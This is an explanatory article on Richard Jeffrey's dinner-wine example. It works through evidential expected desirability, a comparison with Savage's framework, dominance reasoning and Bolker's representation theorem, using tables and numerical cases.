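# Jeffrey's dinner-wine example: choosing a bottle without knowing the main course

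## What is the dinner-wine example, and how does the guest decide?

The dinner-wine example is a decision problem from the first chapter of Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965). A dinner guest has to bring either red or white wine without knowing what the host will serve. Jeffrey used the case to introduce a rule for comparing acts whose results are uncertain. The agent lists the possible outcomes of each act, puts a number on how welcome each outcome would be, and averages those numbers, weighting each by how probable the outcome is if the agent performs the act. The best act is the one with the highest average. Decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose given its beliefs and desires, contains several versions of this rule, and Jeffrey's became known as evidential decision theory.

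Jeffrey (1926–2002) was an American philosopher who worked mainly on probability and rational choice. James M. Joyce, in the encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, calls him perhaps the leading philosophical proponent of Bayesian methods, which treat probabilities as degrees of belief. Jeffrey studied at Chicago with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, designed computers at MIT, and earned his doctorate at Princeton in 1957. He finished his first book, *The Logic of Decision*, during a year at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where the logician Kurt Gödel had invited him. The book's mathematics owes a good deal to Ethan Bolker.

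Its purpose was more philosophical than practical. The lecture slides *what are preferences* quote Jeffrey as saying that the aim was to clarify the notions of subjective probability and subjective desirability. The underlying idea that beliefs and values jointly determine what an agent should do is much older. Jeffrey traced it to the *Port-Royal Logic*, a seventeenth-century French textbook, as Alan Hájek (2004) notes in *In Memory of Richard Jeffrey*.

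### The story and its parts

The guest has agreed to bring the wine but has forgotten whether the host is serving chicken or beef. He has a bottle of white and a bottle of red at home. He has no telephone, so he cannot ask, and he is going by bicycle with room for only one bottle. He therefore has to choose one without knowing the main course. Some versions of the story have fish instead of chicken, which does not change the reasoning.

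In the second edition (1983), the chapter begins with a section on acts, conditions and consequences and another on desirabilities and probabilities. The edition also introduced ratifiability, the requirement that an act still look best supposing one has finally decided to perform it. According to Joyce, Jeffrey added this idea in response to critics who wanted causation in the theory. The guest can choose a bottle using only the more basic notions.

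An *act* is something the agent can do. The guest has two acts, W, bringing white, and R, bringing red. A *condition* is a fact outside the agent's choice that affects how the act turns out. Here the conditions are C, that the host serves chicken, and B, that the host serves beef. The conditions must form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true, so the example excludes a host who serves both dishes or neither. A *consequence* is the outcome of an act and a condition together. Richard Bradley's *Decision Theory* calls acts "options" and conditions "states". In its example, a commuter who takes the bus in heavy traffic buys a ticket and arrives late.

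Two acts and two conditions give four possible consequences. The consequence matrix is a table of these consequences, with a row for each act and a column for each condition.

| | C: chicken | B: beef |
|---|---|---|
| **W: bring white** | white wine with chicken (WC) | white wine with beef (WB) |
| **R: bring red** | red wine with chicken (RC) | red wine with beef (RB) |

The guest picks the row and the host picks the column. The cell descriptions are short because they leave out everything that would be the same in all four, such as the company and the ride home. If bringing red affected the ride home, the descriptions would have to include it.

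### Putting numbers on the outcomes

Next, the guest considers how much he would welcome each consequence, which Jeffrey calls its *desirability*. Suppose the guest holds the conventional view that white goes with chicken and red with beef. Suppose also that he finds red with chicken passable but white with beef unacceptable. The following desirability matrix illustrates such preferences.

| | C: chicken | B: beef |
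|---|---|---|
| **W: bring white** | 1 | −1 |
| **R: bring red** | 0 | 1 |

The two good matches tie for first place, followed by red with chicken and then white with beef. The spacing of the numbers also matters, since red with chicken, at 0, is exactly halfway between white with chicken and white with beef. One way to interpret this is to imagine offering the guest a choice between red with chicken for certain and a fair coin toss that gives him white with chicken on heads and white with beef on tails. Red with chicken belongs at the midpoint if he doesn't care which he gets, and higher if he prefers the sure thing.

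The theory does not require the guest to have this taste. Jeffrey specified on the book's first page, in a passage Hájek quotes, that the probabilities and desirabilities reflect what the agent actually believes and prefers, "irrespective of factual or moral justification". A guest who loves white wine with beef would put different numbers in the table and apply the same rule to them. Hájek adds that even a person who would rather see the world destroyed than have a finger scratched breaks no rule of the theory.

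White is the better bottle if the host serves chicken and red is better if the host serves beef, so desirabilities alone do not determine the choice. The guest also has to consider how likely each dish is. For Jeffrey, a probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures the guest's own confidence. Because he has forgotten the menu entirely, the guest might regard chicken and beef as equally likely.

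| | C: chicken | B: beef |
|---|---|---|
| **W: bring white** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **R: bring red** | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The entries are conditional probabilities. The top left cell is P(C|W), the probability of chicken given that the guest brings white, and the cell below it is P(C|R), the probability of chicken given that he brings red. Jeffrey's format uses a separate row for each bottle so that these probabilities can differ. In the basic story the rows are the same, since the guest thinks chicken equally likely whichever bottle he brings.

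### The calculation

To value an act, the guest multiplies each desirability in its row by the probability in the matching cell and adds the products:

White: (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × −1) = 0

Red: (0.5 × 0) + (0.5 × 1) = 0.5

Red has the higher total, so the guest should bring red. Jeffrey calls such a total an "estimated desirability", which the slides *expected utility* equate with the more common term in their title. This probability-weighted average is also commonly called an "expected value".

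An expected value is an average, so it need not match any possible outcome. White has an expected value of 0, even though an evening with white can only turn out at 1 or −1. Over a hundred such dinners, fifty with chicken and fifty with beef, bringing white every time would score 50 − 50 = 0, while bringing red every time would score 50, or 0.5 per dinner. Jeffrey's rule also applies to a single dinner, because the probabilities describe the guest's confidence about that dinner.

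An act can also have the highest expected value without being the best act under any condition. If the guest owned a rosé that he rated at 0.8 with either dish, its expected value would be 0.8 and he should take it, even though he would be sure to miss the perfect match. The online text *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives another example with the same structure. Ten miners are in one of two shafts. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one kills all ten, and blocking neither saves nine for certain. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one saves only five on average.

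### How sure of chicken must the guest be?

Perhaps the guest half remembers the host mentioning a chicken. Write p for the probability of chicken, still the same whichever bottle he brings, so that the probability of beef is 1 − p. Then:

White: p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

Red: p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p

Red is better when 1 − p is greater than 2p − 1, that is, when p is less than 2/3. At exactly 2/3 both bottles are worth 1/3 and he may take either. Above 2/3 he should take white.

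Comparing the two possible mistakes gives the same threshold. Bringing red instead of white lowers the guest's score by 1 if the dish is chicken, and bringing white instead of red lowers it by 2 if the dish is beef. Because the mistake with beef is twice as bad, white is the better choice only if chicken is more than twice as likely as beef, which means a probability above 2/3. A guest who gives chicken a probability of 0.6 should therefore still bring red, which scores 0.4 against 0.2 for white.

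At even odds, the choice depends very little on the particular numbers. Red wins for any guest who likes the two good matches equally and thinks white with beef is the worst result, whatever the gaps between his values. The 2/3 threshold is more sensitive to the numbers. A second guest might have the same ranking but find red with chicken nearly as bad as white with beef, and value it at −0.9. His threshold is about 0.51. If the probability of chicken is 0.6, he gets 0.2 from white and −0.14 from red, so he should bring white.

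Jeffrey posed a similar problem about travel, which Briggs (2014) reproduces nearly verbatim in *Decision Theory, Problem Set #1*. The train from Las Pulgas to San Francisco takes 8 hours. The plane takes 3 hours, or 15 if fog closes in on the airport, and the forecast chance of fog is 7 in 10. If each hour counts as a loss of one unit, the train is worth −8 and the plane is worth (0.7 × −15) + (0.3 × −3) = −11.4, so the traveller should take the train. In a follow-up question, the reader has to find the "point of balance", the probability of fog at which the two options are equally good, which is 5/12, or about 42 percent.

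Another variant in the same set shows that a shared table is convenient but not necessary. The train now takes 10 hours if there is snow in a mountain pass and 8 if there isn't, while fog still affects only the plane. If snow has a probability of 0.5, the train is worth −9 and still beats the plane. The traveller can work this out without combining fog and snow into one four-column matrix, which would need probabilities the forecast does not supply. The wine guest's problem is simpler because the dish matters to both bottles, so two columns are enough.

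### Changing the scale

Hours give the traveller a ready-made unit. There is no such unit for wine with dinner, and the guest might well object that he has no idea why white with beef should be −1. He does not need one. Suppose he prefers scores that look like marks out of a hundred, and replaces every desirability x with 10x + 50. White with chicken and red with beef become 60, red with chicken becomes 50, and white with beef becomes 40. At even odds the calculation is now:

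White: (0.5 × 60) + (0.5 × 40) = 50

Red: (0.5 × 50) + (0.5 × 60) = 55

Red still wins. Because the probabilities in a row add up to 1, adding 50 to every outcome adds 50 to every act's average, and multiplying every outcome by 10 multiplies every act's average by 10. Neither the order of the acts nor the 2/3 threshold can change, and the same holds for any other positive multiplier and any other added constant. The zero on the first scale is therefore arbitrary, and white's score of 0 does not mean that the guest is indifferent to dinner with white wine. It also makes no sense to ask how many times better red is than white, since the ratio of the two scores changes with the scale. The relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes stay the same. The error with beef is twice as bad as the error with chicken on both scales, by 20 points to 10 on the new one. The second guest's threshold moved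 because his −0.9 changes the relative gaps, which means he has a different taste.

### What a telephone call would be worth

The guest has no telephone, but suppose he could call the host for free and get a truthful answer. He would bring white if the answer were "chicken" and red if it were "beef". Either outcome is worth 1, so his prospects with the call are worth 1 even though he doesn't know what the answer would be. Without the call, his best act is worth 0.5, so the call is worth the difference, 0.5.

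Calling the host helps the guest only if the answer changes his choice. Without a telephone, he would bring red. If the host says beef, he still brings red. If the host says chicken, he switches to white and improves his evening from 0 to 1. The chance of chicken is one half, so the call is worth 0.5 on average. If he is embarrassed to admit that he forgot the menu, he should call only if the embarrassment lowers the value of his evening by less than 0.5. Room for a second bottle on his bicycle would also be worth 0.5, if he didn't mind the extra weight.

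The value of the call varies with how much the guest already knows:

| Probability of chicken | White | Red | Better bottle | Value of the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.75 | red | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | red | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | red | 0.6 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | either | 2/3 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | white | 0.2 |

Information about the main course is worth most to the guest when the probability is 2/3, because the two bottles then look equally good to him. He is most uncertain about the dish at 1/2, but information is worth less there because he already clearly prefers one bottle.

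### Why "white with fish, red with meat" is not enough

Computer scientists who study preferences use the same rule for pairing wine with food as a stock example. Goldsmith, Mattei and Sloan (2014), in *Who is Watching You Eat?*, cite "if main=fish, then prefer white wine to red wine" as a canonical case in their field and note that it is the running example in a well-known paper on CP-nets. A CP-net, or conditional preference network, is a diagram that shows how a person's preferences about one thing depend on other things. Pairing wine with food is common enough that the two fields may have chosen the example independently.

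A CP-net suits a diner in a restaurant, who orders both the main course and the wine and can pick the best combination. Jeffrey's guest chooses only the wine, without knowing the main course, so his conditional preferences (white given chicken, red given beef) don't determine which bottle he should bring. The guest who values red with chicken at 0 and the guest who values it at −0.9 have the same conditional preferences, but if the probability of chicken is 0.6, they should bring different wines.

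Probabilities without desirabilities are not enough for the guest to decide either. *A Constraint Satisfaction Approach to Decision under Uncertainty* (2013) uses a similar example, in which a dinner organiser must choose white or red wine and turkey, beef or fish without being sure which of three guests will come. The paper scores a decision by the probability that it satisfies all the constraints that turn out to apply. If Jeffrey's guest treated the pairing rule as his only constraint and used that score, he would bring white whenever chicken was more likely than beef. If the probability of chicken were 0.6, white would give him the better chance of a correct match but the lower expected desirability, because the score counts white with beef and red with chicken as equal failures.

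## Why does Jeffrey use probabilities conditional on the act?

In the basic story chicken is equally likely whichever bottle the guest brings, so he could have used one probability for each dish and reached the same answer. Jeffrey's rule nevertheless asks for the probability of each dish given each bottle. For white it reads:

des(W) = P(C|W) des(WC) + P(B|W) des(WB)

Here des stands for desirability, and the rule for red has R in place of W.

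Jeffrey later wrote the rule more compactly in the chapter *Decision*, as des A = E(u | A). The right-hand side is the conditional expectation of utility given A, which is the average utility over the possibilities in which A is true, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the guest thinks chicken is 90 percent likely whichever bottle he brings, and that he is equally likely to bring either bottle. White with chicken then has a probability of 0.45, white with beef has a probability of 0.05, and the two outcomes with red have a total probability of 0.5. To value white, he ignores the red outcomes and divides the probabilities of the white ones by 0.5, the probability of white, so that they add up to 1. The weights become 0.9 and 0.1, so the value of white is 0.9(1) + 0.1(−1) = 0.8.

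Dividing by the probability of the act keeps the guest's guess about his own choice from affecting the value of the bottle. If he gave white a probability of only 0.1, the two outcomes in which he brings white would have probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each by 0.1 gives 0.9 and 0.1, as before. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out, a proposition is not undesirable merely because it is unlikely. The calculation fails only if the guest gives white a probability of zero, because he cannot divide by zero.

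### Savage's version of the rule

The best-known alternative comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954) defines an act as a function that assigns one consequence to each state of the world. In the book's example, a man making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. Breaking it into the bowl is the act that assigns a six-egg omelet to the state in which the egg is good, and no omelet and five wasted eggs to the state in which it is rotten. Likewise, bringing white wine would be the function that assigns white with chicken to the state "chicken" and white with beef to the state "beef".

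Savage gives each state a single probability and uses it for every act. The value of white is then P(C) × u(WC) + P(B) × u(WB), where u is utility, Savage's counterpart to desirability. In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, Schmidtz and Wright (2008) say that Savage's probabilities belong to the table's columns, whereas Jeffrey adds a second matrix with a probability for each state given each act. Savage could not simply adopt that matrix because his probabilities apply to states and his acts are functions defined on states, so P(C|W) has no meaning in his framework. Jeffrey treats "the guest brings white" as a proposition like any other, with its own probability.

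The two formulas agree whenever the dish is probabilistically independent of the bottle, meaning that P(C|W) and P(C|R) both equal P(C). Savage's formula is reliable only under that condition, and he required the states in a decision problem to be independent of the acts. Jeffrey wanted a theory without this restriction. Skyrms writes in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990) that the system was originally meant to handle states that depend on acts, and to do so without causal notions.

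### Describing the conditions differently

The probabilities of the states can depend on the act simply because of how the guest describes his problem. In a constructed example that is not Jeffrey's, chicken is again 90 percent likely whichever wine the guest brings, so white, with an expected value of 0.8, is clearly better than red, with 0.1.

Now suppose the guest decides that what matters is whether the wine will suit the dish. "The wine suits the dish" and "the wine does not suit the dish" also form a partition, so he draws up a new desirability matrix using them.

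| | The wine suits the dish | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| **W: bring white** | 1 | −1 |
| **R: bring red** | 1 | 0 |

Red now appears to weakly dominate white, meaning it does at least as well in every column and better in at least one. The two bottles tie if the wine suits the dish, and red is less bad if it doesn't. The guest might conclude, without considering probabilities, that he should bring red.

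He would still go wrong if he applied Savage's formula to this table. If each bottle is equally likely, the overall chance of a match is (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.5. With that probability in both rows, white scores 0 and red scores 0.5. For any probability m of a match, white scores 2m − 1 and red scores m, so red is ahead by 1 − m and white can at best tie.

The mistake is to give both bottles the same chance of a match. White matches the dish if the host serves chicken, so its chance of a match is 0.9, while red's is 0.1. With these conditional probabilities, white scores (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × −1) = 0.8 and red scores (0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 0) = 0.1, the same as in the original table. Savage would have rejected the new table because its states depend on the act, but Jeffrey's guest can use either table.

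### Why the division makes no difference

White that suits the dish is the same thing as white with chicken, so the two descriptions must have the same probability and the same desirability. Likewise, red that suits the dish is red with beef. Changing the column headings from the dish to whether the wine suits it therefore leaves white's row unchanged and swaps the two entries in red's row, in both the probability and desirability matrices. Each desirability is still multiplied by the same probability, so the sum stays the same. If both rows used a single set of column probabilities, red's desirabilities would swap but their weights would not, so the sum can change.

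White is still worth 0.8 if the guest divides the possibilities more finely. The host might roast the chicken or curry it, for example, and the guest might value white at 1.2 with roast chicken and 0.4 with curry. If he thinks that three chickens in four are roasted, white with chicken is worth (0.75 × 1.2) + (0.25 × 0.4) = 1, as before. Given white, the probabilities of roast chicken, curry and beef are 0.675, 0.225 and 0.1, so the value of white is 0.81 + 0.09 − 0.1 = 0.8.

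The guest can combine any two divisions of the conditions into a finer one, with one cell for each possible pairing. Grouping those cells by either original division gives that division's version of the calculation. Both versions add up the same cells with the same weights, so they must agree. Skyrms therefore states Jeffrey's formula for any partition of the conditions.

The argument works because the desirability of white with chicken can itself be an average over roast chicken and chicken curry. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* notes that Jeffrey's theory, unlike Savage's, makes no distinction between desirability and expected desirability. In Savage's theory, consequences must be specific in every respect the agent cares about, so "white with chicken" would not count as a consequence for a guest who cares whether the chicken is roasted or curried.

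### Dominance in Jeffrey's first chapter

The opening chapter of *The Logic of Decision* has a section called "Dominance, and a Fallacy". Dominance reasoning picks the act that does better in every column and ignores how likely the columns are. The textbook chapter *Decision Theory* shows the danger with Jeffrey's example of nuclear deterrence, in which a nation must decide whether to arm, knowing that its rival will do the same. The textbook's illustrative numbers are as follows, with the probability of each outcome given the act in brackets.

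| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| **Arm** | −100 (0.1) | 0 (0.9) |
| **Disarm** | −50 (0.8) | 50 (0.2) |

War is worse when both sides have nuclear weapons, and peace is better without them, because of the risk of accidents. Disarming is therefore 50 points better whether or not there is war. But the probabilities are those of someone who believes in deterrence and thinks war much more likely if the two nations disarm. For that person, arming is worth −10 and disarming −30.

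Under Jeffrey's rule, the choice between arming and disarming depends on how much disarming would raise the probability of war. With these desirabilities, arming is better only if the increase is more than 0.5. The believer in deterrence puts it at 0.7 and so arms, but someone who put it at 0.3 would disarm by the same rule. The fallacy is to think that the desirabilities settle the matter regardless of the increase.

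The same textbook takes an example from the philosopher Paul Weirich in which a student argues that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. The textbook values passing at 18 with study and 20 without, and failing at −5 with study and −3 without. Not studying is 2 points better either way, but passing is 23 points better than failing, so he should study if it would raise his chance of passing by more than 2/23, or about 9 percentage points. Shakespeare's Henry V reasons much like the student when Westmoreland wishes for more troops. The king replies that if the army is to die, fewer men are a smaller loss to the country, and if it is to live, fewer men means a greater share of the honour for each. But more men might have improved the army's chance of living.

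The arithmetic resembles Simpson's paradox, in which one thing outdoes another in every group but has a lower average overall. In the textbook's example, David Justice had a better batting average than Derek Jeter in both 1995 and 1996, but Jeter had the better average over the two years together because a much larger share of his at-bats came in 1996, when both players hit better. Similarly, in the table about matches, red wine does at least as well as white in each column but has a lower average overall because 90 percent of its evenings fall in the worse column.

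Dominance reasoning is sound when the agent's choice makes no difference to the probabilities of the states. Schmidtz and Wright therefore require a single way of dividing the states that makes them independent of the act and also leaves one act dominant. The guest has no such division. If he divides the states by dish, they are independent of the bottle, but neither bottle dominates. If he divides them by whether the wine matches the dish, red dominates, but the probability of a match depends on the bottle.

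### A host who cooks to suit the bottle

So far the host has ignored the wine, but the textbook chapter *Decision Theory* also considers an accommodating host, who perhaps has a full pantry and waits to see the bottle before cooking. The guest is 75 percent confident of a suitable dish whichever wine he brings. White then scores 0.5 and red 0.75, so he should bring red. He would also bring red if he ignored the host's habits and gave chicken and beef equal chances, so in this version conditional probabilities change the scores but not the choice.

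Probabilities conditional on the act change the choice if the host matches the main course to white wine more reliably than to red. In a second constructed case, the probability of chicken is 0.9 if the guest brings white and 0.3 if he brings red.

White: (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × −1) = 0.8

Red: (0.3 × 0) + (0.7 × 1) = 0.7

The guest should bring white. But suppose he uses a single probability of chicken for both bottles and thinks he is equally likely to bring either. That probability is (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.6, which gives white a value of 0.2 and red a value of 0.4, so he brings the wrong bottle. Although 0.6 is the correct overall probability of chicken, it averages over evenings when he brings white and evenings when he brings red, and he is trying to choose between them. No other single probability would give both bottles their correct values, because white is worth 0.8 only if the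 probability of chicken is 0.9, and red is worth 0.7 only if it is 0.3.

The result depends only on each bottle's chance of matching the dish. If white has a chance w of matching and red has a chance r, white is worth 2w − 1 and red is worth r. In the second constructed case, w is 0.9 and r is 0.7, so white is slightly better. If the host were equally good at matching the dish to either wine, red would be the better choice unless the host never made a mistake, because a mismatch with red is less bad for the guest.

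Causal decision theorists, who value acts by what they are expected to cause, accept this calculation. The bottle influences the menu, so the probability of chicken given white is plausibly also the probability that white would lead to chicken. The textbook makes the same point about its own example of an accommodating host.

### Savage's reply and its cost

A defender of Savage can say that "chicken" and "beef" were the wrong states. Savage considers a similar difficulty in his omelet example. The cook may not know whether one rotten egg would spoil the other five, in which case the state "rotten" does not determine what happens. Savage answers that the cook should distinguish four states, according to whether the egg is rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the others. He thought it obvious that this solution works in general, though he allowed that a thorough analysis might not be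 trivial.

The guest can do something similar by treating the host's plan as the state. He can suppose that the host settles on one of four possible plans before seeing the wine.

| | Chicken regardless | Beef regardless | Suit the wine | Clash with the wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability** | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| **W: bring white** | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| **R: bring red** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

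Each column now needs only one probability. White scores 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.8 and red scores 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, the same scores Jeffrey's rule gives. So the case of the accommodating host is not a counterexample to Savage's theory, provided the guest sets up the table properly.

Savage's table takes more work to set up and requires the guest to have more opinions. Probabilities of 0.2, 0, 0.7 and 0.1 for the four plans would fit his beliefs about chicken equally well and give the same two scores. To fill in the table, he has to choose between these sets of numbers, and so decide how likely the host is to be perverse, even though his choice of wine doesn't depend on it. The number of acts also grows. Savage's theorem, which derives an agent's probabilities and utilities from preferences, requires preferences over every function from states to consequences. With four consequences, there are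 16 functions for two dishes and 256 for four plans. Of the 16, only two are things the guest can do, and 12 are absurd, such as one that assigns white with chicken to the state in which the host serves beef.

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* raises a more serious objection. A smoker wondering whether to quit would naturally divide the future by how long she will live. But smoking shortens life, so Savage would need states that don't depend on her choice, such as the ways her body might react to smoking. She may well find such states, but she has to judge which ones are independent of her choice before she can set up the problem, and that judgment is itself a belief about probabilities. Savage hoped to infer an agent's beliefs from her preferences, so his method assumes some of what it was meant to discover. Jeffrey's rule lets her keep her original states and ask how long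 she is likely to live if she quits and if she does not.

Savage called the simplified problems to which people apply his theory "small worlds". He admitted that he could not formulate criteria for selecting them, and thought that selecting them might be a matter of judgment and experience. As Jeffrey (1977) remarked in *Savage's Omelet*, the omelet is the only example in Savage's book. It is an easy case in this respect, because nothing the cook does will make the egg rotten. In the wine case, the suitable states are facts about what the host would cook in response to each bottle, and these bring in the notion of influence that Jeffrey had hoped to do without.

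## How does the example fit into Jeffrey–Bolker theory?

Jeffrey–Bolker theory treats the guest's acts, the conditions and the consequences all as propositions, each with a probability and a desirability. We can think of a proposition as the set of possible situations in which it is true. "The guest brings white" is the top row of the table (WC and WB), "the host serves chicken" is the left-hand column (WC and RC), and "the wine suits the dish" is the diagonal (WC and RB).

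Every selection of cells is a proposition, which makes 16 propositions. They form a Boolean algebra, meaning that negating one or joining two with "or" always gives one of the 16. Selecting all four cells gives T, the proposition that is certain to be true. Selecting none gives a contradiction, which is excluded from the agent's preference ranking. Savage's framework also gave the guest 16 things to rank, but 12 of those were absurd, whereas each of the 15 propositions left here could be true.

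W and R are acts because the guest can make either of them true, while C and B are up to the host, but the algebra doesn't mark this difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* compares this uniform treatment to assessing one's own options from a third-person perspective, and calls it arguably a weakness. The guest must also assign a probability to bringing white, which some philosophers think a person can't do while still deciding.

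### From averaging to the wine rule

A single formula connects the desirabilities in the algebra. If X and Y cannot both be true, then:

des(X or Y) = [P(X) des(X) + P(Y) des(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)]

The desirability of "X or Y" is an average of the two parts, each weighted by its share of their total probability. To derive the wine rule, let X be WC and Y be WB. "WC or WB" is simply W, and the two probabilities add up to P(W), so:

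des(W) = [P(WC)/P(W)] des(WC) + [P(WB)/P(W)] des(WB)

The first fraction is P(C|W) and the second is P(B|W), which gives Jeffrey's rule for white.

The formula also applies to things the guest cannot control. If each of the four cells has a probability of 1/4, chicken is worth (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 and beef is worth (−1 + 1)/2 = 0, so the guest would rather the host served chicken. Jeffrey's chapter *Decision* similarly points out that a person can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing that he cannot affect the weather.

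Preferences of this kind are between pieces of news. In *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, Joyce (2000) takes preferring X to Y to mean that one would rather learn that X is true than that Y is true. Suppose the guest has picked a bottle at random, doesn't know which one he has, and can no longer change it. The expected value of his evening is 0.25, the average of the four cells. Learning that the dish is chicken raises this to 0.5, and learning that it is beef lowers it to 0. If he could still choose the right bottle, learning either would raise it to 1.

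The dish he hopes for depends on which bottle he thinks he has. If the probability of white is w, and the dish is independent of the bottle, chicken is worth w and beef is worth 1 − 2w. Beef is the better news if w is below 1/3.

### What Bolker proved

These calculations start with probabilities and desirabilities, whereas Bolker's theorem starts with preferences and gives conditions under which suitable probabilities and desirabilities exist. In notes for a 1998 symposium on *The Logic of Decision*, Bolker recalled that his interest came partly from quantum mechanics, where expected values also average. *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (Bolker 1966) presented the mathematics, and *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker 1967) related it to Jeffrey's model. Jeffrey wrote in *Axiomatizing the logic of decision* (1978) that the theorem predated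 his book and made it possible.

Some of the conditions concern the guest's preferences. He must be able to compare any two propositions, and if he prefers X to Y and Y to Z, he must prefer X to Z. His preferences must also be continuous. Roughly, this means that if an endless series of ever-wider propositions approaches a limit he prefers to Y, he must prefer the members of the series to Y from some point on.

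Jeffrey–Bolker theory also states averaging as a condition on preferences, without numbers. If X and Y are incompatible and the guest prefers X to Y, he must rank "X or Y" strictly between them. If he is indifferent between X and Y, he must be indifferent between all three. He prefers white with chicken to white with beef, so he must rank "white" between them. This condition is weaker than the independence axiom in other theories, which applies to mixtures of prospects with any probabilities. The Allais paradox, a well-known pattern of choices between lotteries that violates independence, does not directly violate averaging.

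Someone can prefer X to Y without preferring Y's falsity to X's. Jeffrey's example is "death before dishonour", said by someone who would commit suicide if dishonoured. The wine guest also prefers white with chicken, worth 1, to red, worth 0.5. But "not red" means white, which is worth 0, and "not white with chicken" is also worth 0, the average of −1, 0 and 1, so he is indifferent between them.

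The remaining condition on preferences is impartiality, which needs its own example. The algebra must also be complete, so that it contains the disjunction of any collection, even an infinite one, of incompatible propositions in it. Finally, the algebra must be atomless, so that every proposition except the contradiction divides into smaller ones.

Given all this, Bolker proved that there is a probability measure P and a second measure v, which can be negative, such that the guest prefers X to Y exactly when v(X)/P(X) is greater than v(Y)/P(Y). That ratio is desirability, so v is desirability multiplied by probability. In the example, v is 0.25 for WC, −0.25 for WB, 0 for RC and 0.25 for RB. Unlike desirabilities, these values can be added, giving 0 for white and 0.25 for red. Dividing each total by 1/2, the probability of the bottle, gives the bottles' desirabilities, 0 and 0.5, as before.

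### Testing whether two outcomes are equally probable

Impartiality lets us infer probabilities from preferences. White with chicken (WC) and red with beef (RB) are equally desirable, and white with beef (WB) is worse. "WC or WB" is white, and "RB or WB" is beef. The guest is indifferent between white and beef, since both are worth 0. If he thought WC more probable than RB, WC would do more to offset WB, and he would prefer white. His indifference therefore shows that he thinks WC and RB equally probable.

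He can repeat the test using red with chicken as the third proposition. "WC or RC" is chicken and "RB or RC" is red. Both are worth 0.5, so the answer is the same as before. Impartiality requires the same answer for every third proposition that is incompatible with the first two and differs from them in desirability. A guest who was indifferent between white and beef but preferred red to chicken would violate impartiality.

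Jeffrey did not claim that the impartiality axiom was obvious. "The axiom is there because we need it," he wrote, in a passage that the Encyclopedia entry quotes. The entry defends the axiom by arguing that if Z is better than two equally good alternatives, a reasonable person would rather combine Z with the less probable of them, because that leaves a better chance of Z. But this defence of a condition on preferences relies on probabilities, which the preferences were supposed to reveal. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, acknowledges this circularity and replies that Savage's corresponding axiom has the same defect. Savage tests whether two events are equally probable by staking a prize on each, and has to assume that the answer does not depend on the prize. In his 1998 notes, Bolker compares impartiality to the parallel postulate in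 geometry and calls it a thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles.

### Why four cells are too few

The guest's algebra is not atomless, because nothing in it divides white with chicken any further. The theorem therefore does not apply to it, and the preferences it contains leave a great deal open. Suppose a second guest has the same desirabilities for the four cells but gives red with chicken a probability of only 0.1 and the other three 0.3 each. The two guests rank all 15 propositions in the same order:

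| Propositions, best first | First guest | Second guest |
|---|---|---|
| WC; RB; the wine suits the dish | 1 | 1 |
| not WB | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| chicken; red | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| not RC | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| T | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| RC; white; beef; not WC; not RB | 0 | 0 |
| the wine does not suit the dish | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| WB | −1 | −1 |

The first guest gives chicken a probability of 0.5 if he brings red, and the second gives it 0.25, but the difference doesn't show up in any of the preferences in the table.

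Finer propositions do reveal it. Suppose two fair coins are tossed and neither guest cares how they land. Both guests value "white with chicken, or white with beef and two heads" at 0.6, because the bad part is a quarter as probable as the good part. The first guest values chicken at 0.5 and so prefers this proposition to chicken, while the second values chicken at 0.75 and so prefers chicken. The Encyclopedia entry suggests using coin tosses to justify atomlessness, since another toss can always divide a proposition again.

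In an atomless algebra, every outcome can be divided further, as white with chicken was earlier divided into roast and curry, so there are no final consequences. As Broome points out, an outcome's desirability then depends partly on belief, however detailed the outcome is.

### One set of preferences, many sets of beliefs

Even an atomless algebra does not usually determine the guest's probabilities. If P and des fit his preferences, so do P′ and des′, where:

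P′(X) = P(X)(c des(X) + d)

des′(X) = (a des(X) + b) / (c des(X) + d)

The numbers a, b, c and d must meet three conditions. First, ad − bc must be greater than 0, which preserves the ranking. Second, c des(T) + d must equal 1, so that the new probabilities sum to 1. Third, c des(X) + d must be positive for every X, so that no probability is zero or negative. Bolker also proved that there are no other alternatives. If c is 0, d must be 1 and only the familiar change of scale is possible; otherwise the probabilities change too.

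For the guest with four equal probabilities, des(T) is 0.25. If a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.4 and d = 0.9, then c des(T) + d = 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, as required.

| | WC | WB | RC | RB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **des** | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **P′** | 0.325 | 0.125 | 0.225 | 0.325 |
| **des′** | 0.77 | −2 | 0 | 0.77 |

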